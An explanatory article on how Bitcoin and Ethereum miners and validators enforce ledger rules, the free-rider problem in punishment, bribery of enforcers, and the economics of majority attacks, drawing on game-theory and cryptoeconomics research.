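# Bribery and collusion among blockchain validators and miners, and the limits of decentralized enforcement

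## How miners and validators enforce a ledger's rules

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, with no bank or registry in charge. These computers, called nodes, pass transactions to one another and check each one against the same rules, which require that the owner of the coins signed it and had not already spent them. Transactions enter the ledger in batches called blocks. Each block contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so nobody can alter an old block without redoing all the later ones. In Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, participants called miners earn the right to add blocks by using computing power (hashpower). In Ethereum, participants called validators propose blocks and vote on them using coins they have locked up as a deposit (stake). Miners and validators enforce the ledger's rules on other people's transactions and on one another's blocks.

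The case for many enforcers rests on the dangers of relying on one. Grimmelmann and Windawi (2023) note in *Blockchains as Infrastructure and Semicommons* that the sole keeper of a ledger can favour some users over others, take bribes to change entries, or lie about what the ledger contains. If many keepers share the job, none of them can do these things alone. How much several can do together depends on how the system weighs their votes.

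### A payment on Bitcoin

Suppose Alice pays Bob in bitcoin. Her signature proves that she controls the coins, but not that she hasn't already signed them over to Carol. *Bitcoin*, Nakamoto's 2008 paper introducing the system, proposed a way to prevent such double-spending without a central mint.

Alice's software broadcasts the payment. Each miner gathers the new payments it has received into a candidate block and tries to solve a puzzle. The miner adds an arbitrary number to the block and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any data into a string of bits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the string begins with enough zeros, the miner has solved the puzzle; if not, it changes the number and tries again. Each additional zero required doubles the average number of tries, but anyone can check a solution with a single hash. The software adjusts the difficulty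 so that the network as a whole finds a block about every ten minutes.

The successful miner broadcasts the block. Other nodes check every payment in it and discard the block if any payment is invalid. Miners show that they accept a block by building the next one on top of it. The successful miner's reward is new coins plus the fees that Alice and other users attached to their payments. This reward is worth something only if the rest of the network keeps the block, so a miner who includes an invalid payment wastes the electricity used to produce it.

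Sometimes two miners finish a block at nearly the same moment, and nodes need a fork choice, a rule for deciding which of several competing chains is the valid history. Bitcoin's rule is to follow the chain that took the most work. Miners work on whichever block reached them first and switch if the other branch pulls ahead. In this switch, called a reorganization or reorg, competing blocks replace recent blocks that nodes had accepted. Most reorgs are harmless, but Alice could use one to cheat Bob by paying him, collecting the goods, and then publishing a chain she had mined in secret, in which the same coins go back to her.

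Bob can protect himself by waiting for more blocks to be added after the one containing his payment. If Alice controls a share *q* of the hashpower and honest miners control *p* = 1 − *q*, the chance that she ever makes up a deficit of *z* blocks is (*q*/*p*)^*z* when *q* is smaller than *p*, and 1 otherwise. Nakamoto also accounted for the blocks Alice might mine while Bob waits. By that calculation, with 10% of the hashpower she succeeds about 20% of the time after one further block and 0.02% of the time after six. With 30%, Bob must wait for 24 blocks, or four hours, to bring the risk below 0.1%. With 45%, he must wait for 340 blocks, or more than two days, and against half the hashpower no wait is long enough. A Bitcoin payment therefore becomes steadily harder to reverse but never settles at a definite moment, so Bob must decide how much risk to accept.

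### A payment on Ethereum

Ethereum also relied on miners until September 2022, when it switched to validators. Each validator starts by depositing 32 ether, worth about $66,000 at the November price given in EconoTimes' *Staked Ether (ETH) Reaches 36.32% of Supply in Latest Ethereum Reading* (2026). The deposit goes into a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds funds and pays them out when coded conditions are met. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) also treats smart contracts as automatic escrow agents that let strangers trade a payment for a provable act without trusting each other.

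*Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a guide on ethereum.org, describes how Ethereum processes a transaction from signature to settlement. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch of 6.4 minutes. For each slot, the software picks one validator at random as the proposer, who bundles waiting payments into a block and broadcasts it. Other nodes rerun every payment to check the result. A random committee of validators then casts signed votes, called attestations, for the block they see as the head of the chain. Every active validator casts one attestation per epoch. If two branches compete, nodes follow the one with the greater weight of attestations, so Ethereum's fork choice depends on stake, as Bitcoin's depends on hashpower.

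Ethereum adds a second layer of voting, which gives Bob a definite moment when his payment becomes final. The first block of each epoch serves as a checkpoint. When validators with at least two thirds of all stake vote for the link between one checkpoint and the next, the later one becomes "justified". When the checkpoint after that is also justified, the earlier one becomes final. Bob's payment needs two rounds of voting, about thirteen minutes in total, after the epoch in which it entered the ledger. eth2book.info's *Technical Overview* explains that a Bitcoin-style node has to switch to a heavier chain even if an attacker built it in secret, whereas an Ethereum node ignores any branch that conflicts with a finalized block. A finalized block can be reverted only if a large share of validators provably break the rules.

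### Why one third, one half and two thirds matter

A ledger needs two properties that are in tension. Safety means that honest nodes never accept conflicting histories, and liveness means that valid transactions are eventually included.

If 100 validators have equal stakes, 67 of them must agree to make a block final. Any two groups of 67 have at least 34 members in common, because 67 + 67 − 100 = 34. Two conflicting blocks can therefore both become final only if at least 34 validators vote for both, and their signatures prove that they did. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, another ethereum.org guide, describes how an attacker with 34 votes could do this by timing messages so that half of the 66 honest validators see one block first and half see the other. Each block then gets 34 + 33 = 67 votes. If the same 34 validators instead withheld their votes, only 66 would remain, one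 too few to make any block final.

Raising the quota makes it harder to finalize conflicting blocks but easier to stop finality, and lowering it does the opposite. If 80 of 100 validators must approve a block, at least 60 would have to vote for both of two conflicting blocks to finalize them, but 21 could stop finality by staying silent. With a quota of 60, it would take 41 to stop finality but only 20 to finalize conflicting blocks. With a quota of two thirds, either attack takes about a third of the validators.

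An attacker with more than half the votes controls the fork choice because it can decide which branch is heaviest. The same is true of a majority of hashpower in Bitcoin. With 67 of 100 votes, an attacker meets the finalization quota alone and can finalize whatever it chooses without deceiving other validators.

*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) shows that these limits extend beyond the design of two particular systems. If two groups hold equal resources in a system whose members may come and go, each must carry on when it hears nothing from the other, or the ledger would stop. A dishonest group can exploit this by building its own history in private and publishing it later. A newcomer then sees two histories with equal backing and cannot tell which group was honest.

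The argument for one third uses three groups with equal resources and a network that delays messages between the first and third for a long time. The middle group is dishonest. It talks to both of the others and pretends to each that it has heard nothing from the other. The first and third groups each see two thirds of the resources taking part, so both continue, and their histories conflict. This argument depends on message delays having no known limit. The attack is harder for someone who cannot disrupt the network.

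### Three harms, and the evidence they leave

An attacker can censor, reorder or reverse transactions. But no share of hashpower or stake lets an attacker create coins from nothing or spend someone else's coins, because every node would reject the block.

| Harm | Share of power needed | Proof against the culprits |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a transaction out of one block | A single turn to add a block | None |
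| Keeping it out for good | More than half | None |
| Reordering transactions within a block | A single turn to add a block | None; any order is valid |
| Reversing recent blocks | More than half; less with luck or good timing | Usually none |
| Reversing finalized Ethereum blocks | Just over a third with control of message timing; two thirds without | Contradictory signed votes from at least a third of stake |

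A single proposer can do little to censor a transaction, since the next proposer can include it. If half of Ethereum's proposers refuse Alice's payment, she waits two slots on average, or 24 seconds. If nine tenths refuse, she waits about two minutes. To block the payment permanently, a majority must also refuse to build on any block that contains it, so that those blocks are left out of the heaviest chain. A missing transaction doesn't prove censorship, because the proposer may never have received it or may have had better-paying ones to include.

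The ethereum.org guides are not quite consistent about what defends against a 51% attack. According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, the protocol would destroy the attacker's stake. But slashing, the confiscation of stake on proof of a forbidden act, covers validators who propose two blocks for one slot or cast contradictory votes. A majority can omit Alice's payment without doing either. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* is more convincing in arguing that the defence depends on users, who could abandon the attacker's chain.

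Reordering transactions takes even less power. A proposer who sees a large purchase coming can buy first and sell to the purchaser at a higher price. This kind of profit is called maximal extractable value, or MEV. A validator with 1% of the stake gets a chance to reorder transactions about every twenty minutes.

Reversal is the only harm that can leave good evidence, and it does so only past a certain point. Bitcoin nodes that were online will notice that several blocks have vanished, but the replacement chain looks like an honest one, and the ledger can't take away the miner's equipment. Recent Ethereum blocks can be reversed in similar ways. Neuder and colleagues described one method in 2020. An attacker with 30 of every committee's 100 votes proposes a block but keeps the block and its votes secret. When the next proposer publishes an honest block, the attacker releases the hidden block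 and votes together. Other validators see the late block 30 votes ahead and vote for it, so the honest block drops out of the chain.

Ethereum's developers responded by giving each block that arrives on time a temporary bonus equal to 40 votes, which outweighs 30 votes. The bonus does not stop an attacker with more than a third of the votes. With 34 votes from each of two successive slots, the attacker has 68, which outweigh the 66 honest votes after the bonus lapses. This attack doesn't require anyone to sign contradictory messages, and a deliberately late block looks like one delayed by a bad connection.

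Reversing a finalized Ethereum block would expose at least a third of all staked ether to slashing. Validators had 43.8 million ether staked at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026), so at least 14.6 million would be at risk. An attacker with two thirds of the stake could control all future blocks without casting the contradictory votes that slashing punishes. If it rewrote finalized blocks, its votes would still prove the violation, but people outside the protocol would have to act on that evidence.

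### Who the enforcers are, and how they fail

These vote counts don't account for participants' motives. Researchers commonly sort participants into three types. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when breaking it would be more profitable. Rational participants do whatever is most profitable. Byzantine participants may do anything, whether from malice or because their machines have failed. Nakamoto's defence of Bitcoin concerned rational miners, arguing that one with a majority "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules" than to ruin the currency in which the rewards are paid. That argument gives little protection against a saboteur or a miner who is offered more than the rewards.

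The mix of rational and altruistic validators can matter more than the attacker's own stake. In the model of Soóki-Tóth and colleagues, rational validators deviate whenever a bribe exceeds what they would earn honestly. If a briber holds 10% of the stake and rational validators hold half of the rest, the briber can control 55% of the votes by paying them enough. Nobody can tell from the ledger how much stake rational validators hold, because they behave exactly like altruistic ones until someone offers them a bribe.

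It follows that the same pattern of votes can have quite different causes. Say 40 of the 100 validators suddenly stop voting:

- **Overpowering:** one attacker has acquired all 40 and switched them off.
- **Bribery:** the 40 belong to independent owners, and an outsider is paying each of them to stay silent.
- **Collusion:** the owners have agreed among themselves to depart from the protocol for their own gain, with or without an outside payer. A Bitcoin example is a majority cartel that ignores outsiders' blocks and keeps all the rewards, which Grimmelmann and Windawi describe.
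- **Accident:** the 40 run the same client (the program with which a node takes part in the blockchain), and it has a bug. Or they sit on the same machine. One node can host thousands of validators, and eth2book.info warns that 600,000 validators are a long way from 600,000 independent actors.

Ethereum's automatic response is the same whether validators plotted against the ledger or installed a faulty update. After more than four epochs without finality, the protocol starts to drain the deposits of validators who are not voting with the rest, until those who are voting hold two thirds of the remaining stake. Here the silent group's stake would have to shrink from 40 units to 30, so its members would lose a quarter of their deposits.

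Punishing a cheat normally burdens the punisher, so each member of a group has a reason to leave the job to others. Code that confiscates a deposit as soon as proof arrives seems to remove that burden, but it works only as long as miners and validators choose to run it, and they may be open to bribes.

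## The free-rider problem in punishment, and the argument that code removes it

Economists study cheating and punishment with public goods games, in which each member of a group can put money into a common pot that benefits everyone. The sums below come from *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012).

Five players each decide whether to contribute 50 cents. The organizer multiplies the pot by 3.1 and divides it equally among all five, including anyone who gave nothing. If everyone contributes, the pot grows from €2.50 to €7.75 and each player makes a profit of €1.05. But a player who contributes 50 cents gets only 31 cents of it back (0.50 × 3.1 ÷ 5), because the multiplied amount is split five ways. If one player keeps his money and the others contribute, he makes €1.24 while they make 74 cents each. Every player has this incentive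 to keep the money, and if all five do, nobody makes a profit.

Now suppose that players can fine one another after seeing who contributed. For 50 cents, Alice can take €1 away from Dan.

| Player | Choice | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | Keeps his 50 cents and loses €1 to the fine | €0.24 |
| Alice | Contributes and pays to fine Dan | €0.24 |
| Bob, Carol and Eve | Contribute and leave the fine to Alice | €0.74 |

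The fine works, since Dan would have made more, €1.05, by contributing. If he contributes from then on, each of the others makes 31 cents more per round. Alice recovers her 50 cents within two rounds, but Bob gets the same benefit without paying. Bob is a second-order free rider, someone who benefits from the punishment of cheats but leaves its cost to others. If players copy whoever earns the most, they will copy Bob rather than Alice. Eventually nobody will pay for fines, and players will then earn more by copying Dan.

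Alice could also fine Bob for failing to fine Dan, but that would cost her still more, and Carol could leave this job to her as well. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014) point out in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life* that the same logic applies at every further level of punishment. They add that when everyone contributes, there is nobody to fine, so Alice and Bob act alike and earn the same. The number of people willing to punish can then fall by chance, and this goes unnoticed until someone cheats and isn't punished.

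### Paying for punishment in advance

Alice's fine is an example of peer punishment, in which individuals punish cheats at their own expense. In pool punishment, members pay a fee beforehand to a standing institution that does the punishing, much as taxpayers fund a police force. The fee is due even when nobody cheats. But the institution can see at once who has not paid it, even if everyone has contributed to the main pot, and can fine Bob as well as Dan.

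Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) compared the two systems in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*. In their model, players meet in random groups of five, tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally try something else at random. A contribution costs 1 unit, and the organizer triples it and divides it among the other players. Membership of the punishment pool costs 0.7. Players can also stay out of the game for a safe income. In a population of 100, the formulas give these long-run shares:

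| Punishment on offer | If second-order free riders go free | If they pay fines too |
|---|---|---|
| Pool only | 14% pay into the pool | Nearly everyone pays into the pool |
| Peer only | 94% are peer punishers | 94% are peer punishers |
| Both | 95% are peer punishers | Nearly everyone pays into the pool |

A pool is fragile without fines for non-payers because leaving it saves 0.7 units a round. Peer punishers pay nothing when nobody cheats. Fining non-payers makes the pool very stable, but each member earns 1.3 units a round instead of the 2 they could earn if everybody contributed and nobody paid for punishment. Both systems also depend on players being free to stay out of the game. When Sigmund and colleagues made it compulsory, free riders took over.

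The fine for non-payers must also be large enough to make paying the fee worthwhile. Perc (2012) derives the condition in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*. Let the fee be *β*, the fine for not contributing to the pot *γ*, and the fine for contributing but not paying the fee a fraction *δ* of *γ*. Paying is then worthwhile only if *δγ* is greater than *β*. Perc simulated players on a grid, with a fee of 1 and a fine of half *γ* for those who contributed but dodged the fee. The dodgers eliminated the fee-payers when *γ* was 1.99, and the reverse happened at 2.01. Under favourable conditions, the pool could cover its costs even if half the population contributed nothing to the pot, but only once the dodgers were gone. Perc acknowledges that the switch is this abrupt partly because the model is simple.

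The rule that non-payers must face fines has an exception. In *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014), players learn whether a punishment pool exists before they decide whether to contribute, and one fee is enough to set it up. Many players become opportunists, who never pay the fee but contribute whenever they see a pool. A single payer can therefore get a whole group of opportunists to contribute, which may be worth the fee even if nobody else pays it. With costs like those in the model of Sigmund and colleagues, the population settles at about 77% opportunists and 23% payers, and everyone contributes in 73% of groups. Penalties written into public code are also visible in advance, so a blockchain may be able to tolerate some second-order free riding.

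Traulsen and colleagues tested the main predictions on 20 groups of five volunteers. In each round, a player could take a safe 40 cents or join the game. Supporting the punishment pool, which the experimenters called the "police", cost 50 cents and added €1 to the fine on every cheat. Players decided whether to support it before seeing who had contributed. Each group played two practice games and then a final game of 25 rounds. In the final game, six groups had peer punishment, six had the police and eight had both. For the first 10 rounds, only those who gave nothing to the pot could be fined. After that, contributors who did not punish faced the same fine.

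In the eight groups that had both systems, support for the police rose once non-payers faced fines. Over the last 10 rounds, a majority of players paid for the police 87.5% of the time, and no round had three or more peer punishers. But average profits under the police, with fines for non-payers, were about 51 cents a round, less than half of the €1.05 available if everyone contributed and nobody paid for punishment. Contrary to one prediction, a majority punished in only 27% of the last 10 rounds in the groups limited to peer punishment, where players had little reason to punish because few cheated. However, six groups are too few to show that the true figure is below half.

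The volunteers chose whether to contribute to a punishment pool, but the experimenters made sure that the punishment was carried out. Sigmund and colleagues also left open how a group would set up such a pool and who would oversee the people running it.

### When the punisher takes bribes

*Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) extends the model of Sigmund and colleagues by adding players who bribe the central authority, which always accepts. A bribe costs 0.35 units in the simulations, whereas an honest pool member pays 1.7 in contributions and fees.

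In this model, harsher central punishment makes corruption worse. When the authority imposes mild fines, peer punishers make up about 93% of the population and bribers only 1%. When it imposes severe fines, 35% of players pay into the pool, 20% stay out of the game, 19% offer bribes and 11% cheat without bribing anyone. The authority fines peer punishers for not paying into the pool, so severe fines drive out the players who would punish bribers directly. Cooperation recovers when players can both pay into the pool and punish cheats themselves. Players who do both reach 96% of the population, even under severe fines.

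Abdallah and colleagues explain that if one punisher lets a corrupt player off, another can step in. That is a good argument for having many enforcers, but it is easier to support in their model because they assume that only the central authority, and never a peer punisher, takes bribes.

Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2019) dropped that assumption in *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers*. Their punishers pay a fee to join the pool and may then take bribes from the cheats they are supposed to fine. A cheat offers a bribe with probability *q* and a punisher accepts with probability *p*, so a bribe replaces the fine with probability *pq*. The cheat pays *h*, the punisher receives *b*, and the fine *B* is at least as large as *h*. On average:

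- each punisher costs a cheat (1 − *pq*)*B* + *pqh*;
- each cheat earns a punisher *pqb*.

If the punisher's gain is greater than the cheat's loss, contributors, cheats and punishers can coexist in stable proportions. If the gain equals the loss, the proportions can rise and fall in a cycle. If the gain is smaller, either the swings in these proportions grow until each group dominates in turn, or cooperation collapses and everyone cheats.

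The stable outcome requires an odd kind of bribe, in which the punisher receives more than the cheat pays. Because *B* is at least *h*, the cheat loses at least *h* on average. The punisher can therefore gain more than the cheat loses only if *b*, the amount received, is greater than *h*, the amount paid. In Liu and colleagues' example, the cheat pays 0.1 and the punisher receives 0.8. An ordinary bribe only moves money from one person to another, so *b* equals *h*, and the model then produces only cycles or collapse.

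The outcome depends on whether corruption pays well enough to attract punishers. In their examples, a punisher loses 0.9 units per round, 0.5 to a fee and a net 0.4 on the contribution to the pot. In a group with four cheats, average bribes of 0.32 from each add up to 1.28, which is enough to keep the cycle going. Bribes of 0.2 add up to only 0.8, and everyone ends up cheating. In the cycle, widespread cheating makes punishment lucrative, so punishers multiply and drive out the cheats. Contributors who do not pay the fee then do better than the punishers, and the cheats return once the punishers are gone.

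Liu and Chen (2022) reached a more mixed result in *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors*, which models punishment by a randomly chosen leader. Bribery reduces cooperation if contributors offer bribes more often than cheats do, and increases it if cheats offer them more often. But the bribes do not make the leader less likely to punish, so they act as an extra tax on whoever pays them. A cheat who bribes a miner or validator expects to escape the penalty, so the 2019 model is the closer comparison.

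### Guarding the guardians

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz distinguished the game that lawmakers want people to play from the "true game", which also includes illegal moves. An arrangement can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing strategy alone, when only legal moves count. It may no longer be one if a player can do better by breaking the law. Enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones to everyone, including the enforcers.

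If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz thought societies could often escape this regress. Some guards are honest and have the power to discipline others. Voters can dismiss officials who tolerate corruption. Ambitious officials may expose it to advance their careers, as in a sting operation he described, which brought down an agency whose staff shared their bribes with their supervisors. Three guards could also watch one another in a circle, with the first guarding the treasure and watching the third, the second watching the first, and the third watching the second. Hurwicz said this would work if being watched made each guard honest. It would fail if all three agreed to split the treasure.

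He also mentioned devices that need no human guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit, but considered them "perhaps least important". Supporters of automatic enforcement expect much more from such devices. *Smart treaties (2025)* proposes using smart contracts for agreements between states, where penalties are otherwise hard to enforce without violating sovereignty.

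A smart contract still needs people to run it. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) describes a smart contract's commitment as being as strong as the network's cryptographic security, but this leaves out the motives of the people who keep the ledger. Auer, Monnet and Shin (2021), in *Distributed Ledgers and the Governance of Money*, apply Hurwicz's question to validators. They note that no technology can force a validator to sign a given transaction. In their model, validators refuse bribes only if they earn more than their costs and so have something to lose. One well-paid validator is the best choice if future earnings matter enough to validators. Otherwise, several validators and smaller transactions, which are less tempting to falsify, can be better.

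### A court without a judge

*Smart Contract Templates* (2016) points out that a network can enforce only obligations under its own control. A smart contract can hold Dan's deposit, but it cannot verify whether he delivered the goods he promised.

Matsushima and Noda (2020) propose a way around this limit in *Mechanism Design with Blockchain Enforcement*. Their "digital court" is a smart contract that relies on the parties to an agreement as its jury. For the five players in the public goods game, it would work as follows:

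1. Each player deposits more than they could gain by cheating. Dan gains 19 cents by keeping his money, so €1 is plenty. Each player also adds a small deposit for jury service.
2. The players decide whether to contribute to the pot, and everyone sees what the others did.
3. Each player reports to the contract who broke the agreement.
4. If a majority of the other four report Dan, the contract takes his €1.
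5. If the five reports about Dan disagree, every player loses the small deposit for that verdict. The contract destroys the money, so nobody profits from the dispute.

If everyone expects the others to tell the truth, each player does best by telling the truth. This includes Dan, whose report does not count towards his verdict but could cost him his jury deposit. Apart from a small network fee for each report, Alice and Bob now make the same profit, and neither has to pay to fine Dan.

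But the players might all lie. If Bob expects everyone else to acquit Dan, an honest report would cost him his jury deposit without changing the verdict. Matsushima and Noda show that no smart contract can rule this out if players care only about money, because the rewards for reporting are the same whether Dan is guilty or innocent.

The proposed solution relies on a few jurors who dislike lying. Jurors can choose any number from 0 (innocent) to 1 (guilty), and they lose money when their numbers differ. An honest juror leans towards the truth, so a selfish juror who might be matched with one has a reason to report a slightly more truthful number than the other selfish jurors. Because all selfish jurors reason this way, their reports move step by step to the truth. The solution doesn't need many honest jurors, but jurors must believe that honest ones are more common than those who enjoy lying.

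The court will enforce any agreement, however harmful. Matsushima and Noda warn that bidders could use the court to rig an auction, since no judge checks whether their agreement is legal. They assume that nobody can tamper with the contract. That assumption is wrong if miners or validators can keep the jurors' reports off the ledger or reverse the payment that follows.

### The argument in four premises

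Ethereum's slashing uses a similar threat against the enforcers themselves. The argument that automatic enforcement solves the free-rider problem, for Dan or for a validator, depends on four premises:

1. **Violations leave evidence that code can check.** A program must be able to tell that someone broke the rules, for example from two contradictory signatures. A profitable violation that leaves no evidence, or looks just like an honest fault, would refute this premise.
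2. **The penalty runs without anyone choosing to bear its cost.** The contract takes Dan's deposit whether or not Alice is willing to pay for a fine. The premise would be false if someone had to spend money on finding or reporting violations and could leave that work to others, or if the penalty also harmed people who had followed the rules.
3. **No coalition able to block or reverse the penalty gains by doing so.** Dan might offer miners or validators part of the deposit he is about to lose. To refute this premise, it would be enough to show that a sufficiently large group could earn more from the bribe, or from a share in the original cheating, than it would lose in rewards, stake and the value of its coins.
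4. **The enforcers decide independently.** A hundred validators are a safeguard against a few corrupt ones only if their decisions are separate. Evidence that one owner, one piece of software or a private agreement determines many of their votes would count against this.

If all four premises are true, there is no second-order free-rider problem, because nobody has to take on Alice's role and Bob has no burden to avoid. The regress of guards also ends, because the people who could stop the penalty have no reason to do so.

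## Majority attacks and what they cost

Nakamoto expected a miner with most of the hashpower to follow the rules, because it would earn more new coins than everyone else combined, and stealing back its own payments could reduce the value of those coins.

The argument holds only if the attacker has a long-term stake in the coin, such as a large holding of bitcoins or the prospect of earning them for years. It doesn't apply to someone who rents hashpower for an afternoon and sells the proceeds the same day. Even an established miner may have less to lose than Nakamoto supposed. Anyone can start mining, so newcomers join until electricity and equipment cost about as much as the rewards are worth. A miner who gives up future rewards therefore also avoids future costs of about the same size.

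### The price of deterrence

In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2024) uses this to derive a limit on how much value a blockchain can protect. Let *N* be the honest miners' hashpower, *c* the cost of running one unit of hashpower for the ten minutes it takes to find a block, and *p* the reward for a block.

1. **Free entry.** Miners join while the reward exceeds their costs and leave when it doesn't, so *Nc* = *p*.
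2. **Deterrence.** An outsider needs more hashpower than all the honest miners together, say *A* times as much, where *A* is greater than 1. If the attack takes as long as the honest miners need to find *t* blocks, it costs *A* × *Nc* × *t*. This has to exceed *V*, the value the attacker can gain.
3. **The two combined.** Putting *p* in place of *Nc* gives *p* > *V* ÷ (*At*).

The network must pay *p* every ten minutes for as long as it runs, whereas the attacker collects *V* once. Budish compares this with guarding a bank. A robber must get past the guards and also risks police reinforcements and prison, and one police force can protect thousands of banks. Bitcoin has only the equivalent of the guards, so *p* must be a thousand times larger to deter a theft a thousand times larger.

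Suppose an attacker spreads fraudulent payments over an hour and the recipients wait another hour before handing over the goods. Budish calculates that the cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest hashpower, or 59% of the combined total. It lasts about as long as 14 blocks normally take, and the attacker mines about 20 blocks. A bare majority of 51% would cost almost three times as much, because the attacker could need many hours to get ahead. Each Bitcoin block now earns 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees. Ignoring fees, the attack costs 20 × 3.125 = 62.5 bitcoins, or $6.25 million at a round price of $100,000 per bitcoin. It is profitable if the attacker can steal more than that.

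Miners receive about 164,000 new bitcoins a year, roughly 2,600 times the amount they protect. Deterring a theft of 10,000 bitcoins would take a reward of 500 bitcoins per block, or 26 million a year, which is more than the 21 million that will ever exist. Longer waits help, but not enough. If the payments and the wait together took a week, the threshold would rise to about 3,400 bitcoins.

This reward resembles the fee for a punishment pool, since users pay for protection whether or not anyone attacks. At present they pay mostly through new coins, which dilute the value of existing holdings, so nobody who owns bitcoin can avoid contributing. But the number of new coins per block halves about every four years, so miners will depend increasingly on transaction fees. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) cites Raphael Auer's finding that these fees have a free-rider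 problem of their own. Each user benefits from the security that other people's fees buy, and has little reason to offer more than it takes to get a payment into a block.

### Attacks that pay for themselves

The attack has a gross cost of 62.5 bitcoins, but once the attacker's chain becomes the accepted history, the attacker collects 62.5 bitcoins in rewards for its 20 blocks. The net cost is then zero, so stealing any amount is profitable.

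Budish proves this for an ideal case in which the attacker's costs are no higher than other miners', the puzzle does not get harder during the attack, and the coin keeps its value. He considers it unrealistic to assume no friction at all. Moroz and colleagues account for friction by calculating the net cost as (*κ* + *Δ*) × *e* × *p*, where *κ* is the fraction by which renting so much hashpower raises its price, *Δ* is the fraction of its value that the coin loses, and *e* is the number of blocks the recipient waits for. With a six-block wait, a 20% rise in the rental price and a 10% fall in the coin's value, an attack on Bitcoin would cost 0.3 × 6 × 3.125, or about 5.6 bitcoins.

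For Bitcoin, the rental price is the more serious obstacle. In February 2020, NiceHash, a marketplace for hashpower, offered only about 0.5% of Bitcoin's total hashpower. For Expanse, a small coin, it regularly offered 70 times the coin's total.

*"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* (Gans and Halaburda, 2023) shows that the cost can even be negative for attackers who already mine the coin. Suppose a miner with 60% of the hashpower moves all of it to a secret chain. It finds as many blocks per day as before, at the same cost, but the secret chain grows at only 60% of the network's usual speed. Users keep sending payments at the usual rate, so about 67% more arrive between blocks. If blocks were already full, the miner can now fill each one with payments that offer higher fees. When it publishes the longer chain, the network discards the other miners' blocks, and the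 miner comes out ahead without having reversed any payment of its own.

A miner with somewhat less than half the hashpower can do the same by adding power from outside or renting it from other miners. An attacker who starts with no hashpower has a small positive cost because it must outpace the entire network. Its blocks therefore come faster than usual, leaving it fewer payments to choose from for each block.

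Miners gain little from the attack while fees are low. In February 2020, fees typically added between 0.5% and 2.5% to the new coins in a Bitcoin block. If fees add 2% and the attack raises them by half, the miner's income rises by about 1%, and a 1% fall in the price of the coin would cancel the gain. Gans and Halaburda assume the price does not fall, because they want to know what the protocol can do without outside help. Their result will matter more as fees replace new coins. It also matters because small, repeated attacks of this kind would be hard to notice.

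### What the attacker stands to lose

Bitcoin miners use chips that can only compute Bitcoin's hash function. Budish estimates that all of Amazon's cloud computers together would provide about 0.05% of Bitcoin's hashpower. An attacker therefore has to own the special chips or borrow them from someone who does, and the owner will lose heavily if an attack makes them worthless.

Budish assumes that equipment accounts for 40% of mining costs and that its owners need a return of 50% a year to cover depreciation and risk. A reward of 3.125 bitcoins per block then supports equipment worth about 156,000 bitcoins. That is 2,500 times the 62.5 bitcoins that an attack costs in running expenses. An attacker who is already a miner needs about half the existing equipment, worth about 78,000 bitcoins.

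But the equipment loses value only if the coin does. When the coin's price falls, the electricity bill stays the same, so the equipment loses a larger share of its value than the coin. On the same assumptions, a 20% fall in the price halves the value of the equipment, and a 40% fall wipes it out. If the price holds, the attacker can keep mining or sell the equipment.

Specialized mining chips protect the largest coin that uses them but may leave smaller coins more exposed, because the chips work on any coin with the same hash function. Bitcoin Cash, a spin-off of Bitcoin, had about a twentieth of Bitcoin's hashpower in February 2020. According to Moroz and colleagues, one large Bitcoin mining pool (a group of miners who combine their power and share the rewards) could have brought more than three times the hashpower of the whole Bitcoin Cash network. After ruining Bitcoin Cash, the pool's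 members could have gone back to mining bitcoin with the same machines.

A price collapse would also be a poor punishment. Bob, who followed the rules, would lose as much per coin as the attacker, so it fails the test that a penalty should not harm the innocent. It would also reward anyone who had bet on the collapse. In April 2024, investors held about $24 billion in Bitcoin futures on the main cryptocurrency exchanges, and Budish values all Bitcoin mining equipment at about $12.5 billion. A saboteur with a large enough bet against the coin could write off the machines and still make a profit. Building such a position unnoticed would be difficult, and cashing it in could lead to prison. The threat of prison is a real deterrent, but it comes from the courts, which Bitcoin's design was supposed to make unnecessary. Ethereum uses slashing to try to punish only the attacker.

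### Victims who fight back

If hashpower is cheap enough for an attacker to rent, the victim can rent it too. Moroz and colleagues model an exchange that has lost a payment and mines on the original chain until it is the longest again. The attacker then does the same on its own chain, and the two enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps spending money to win a payment that only one of them can have.

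Suppose an attacker and an exchange are contesting a $10,000 payment. Each attack or counterattack has a net cost of $2,500 and lowers the coin's value by 10% of the original. After the seventh attack in the series, which is the attacker's fourth, the payment is worth $3,000, so the attacker would still make $500 if the exchange gave up. The exchange would have to spend $2,500 on a counterattack to recover $2,000. But if giving up would cost it $1,500 in lost reputation, it does better to counterattack and lose $500. Another attack would then cost the attacker more than the payment is worth, so the exchange wins.

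An attacker who can work this out has no reason to start. The exchange would retaliate against the seventh attack, which makes that attack a waste of money, and the same reasoning rules out the fifth, the third and the first. Moroz and colleagues show that this holds whenever the victim's loss of reputation exceeds the amount by which each attack reduces the value of the disputed payment, which is $1,000 in this example. In theory, a credible threat of retaliation prevents every attack without being carried out.

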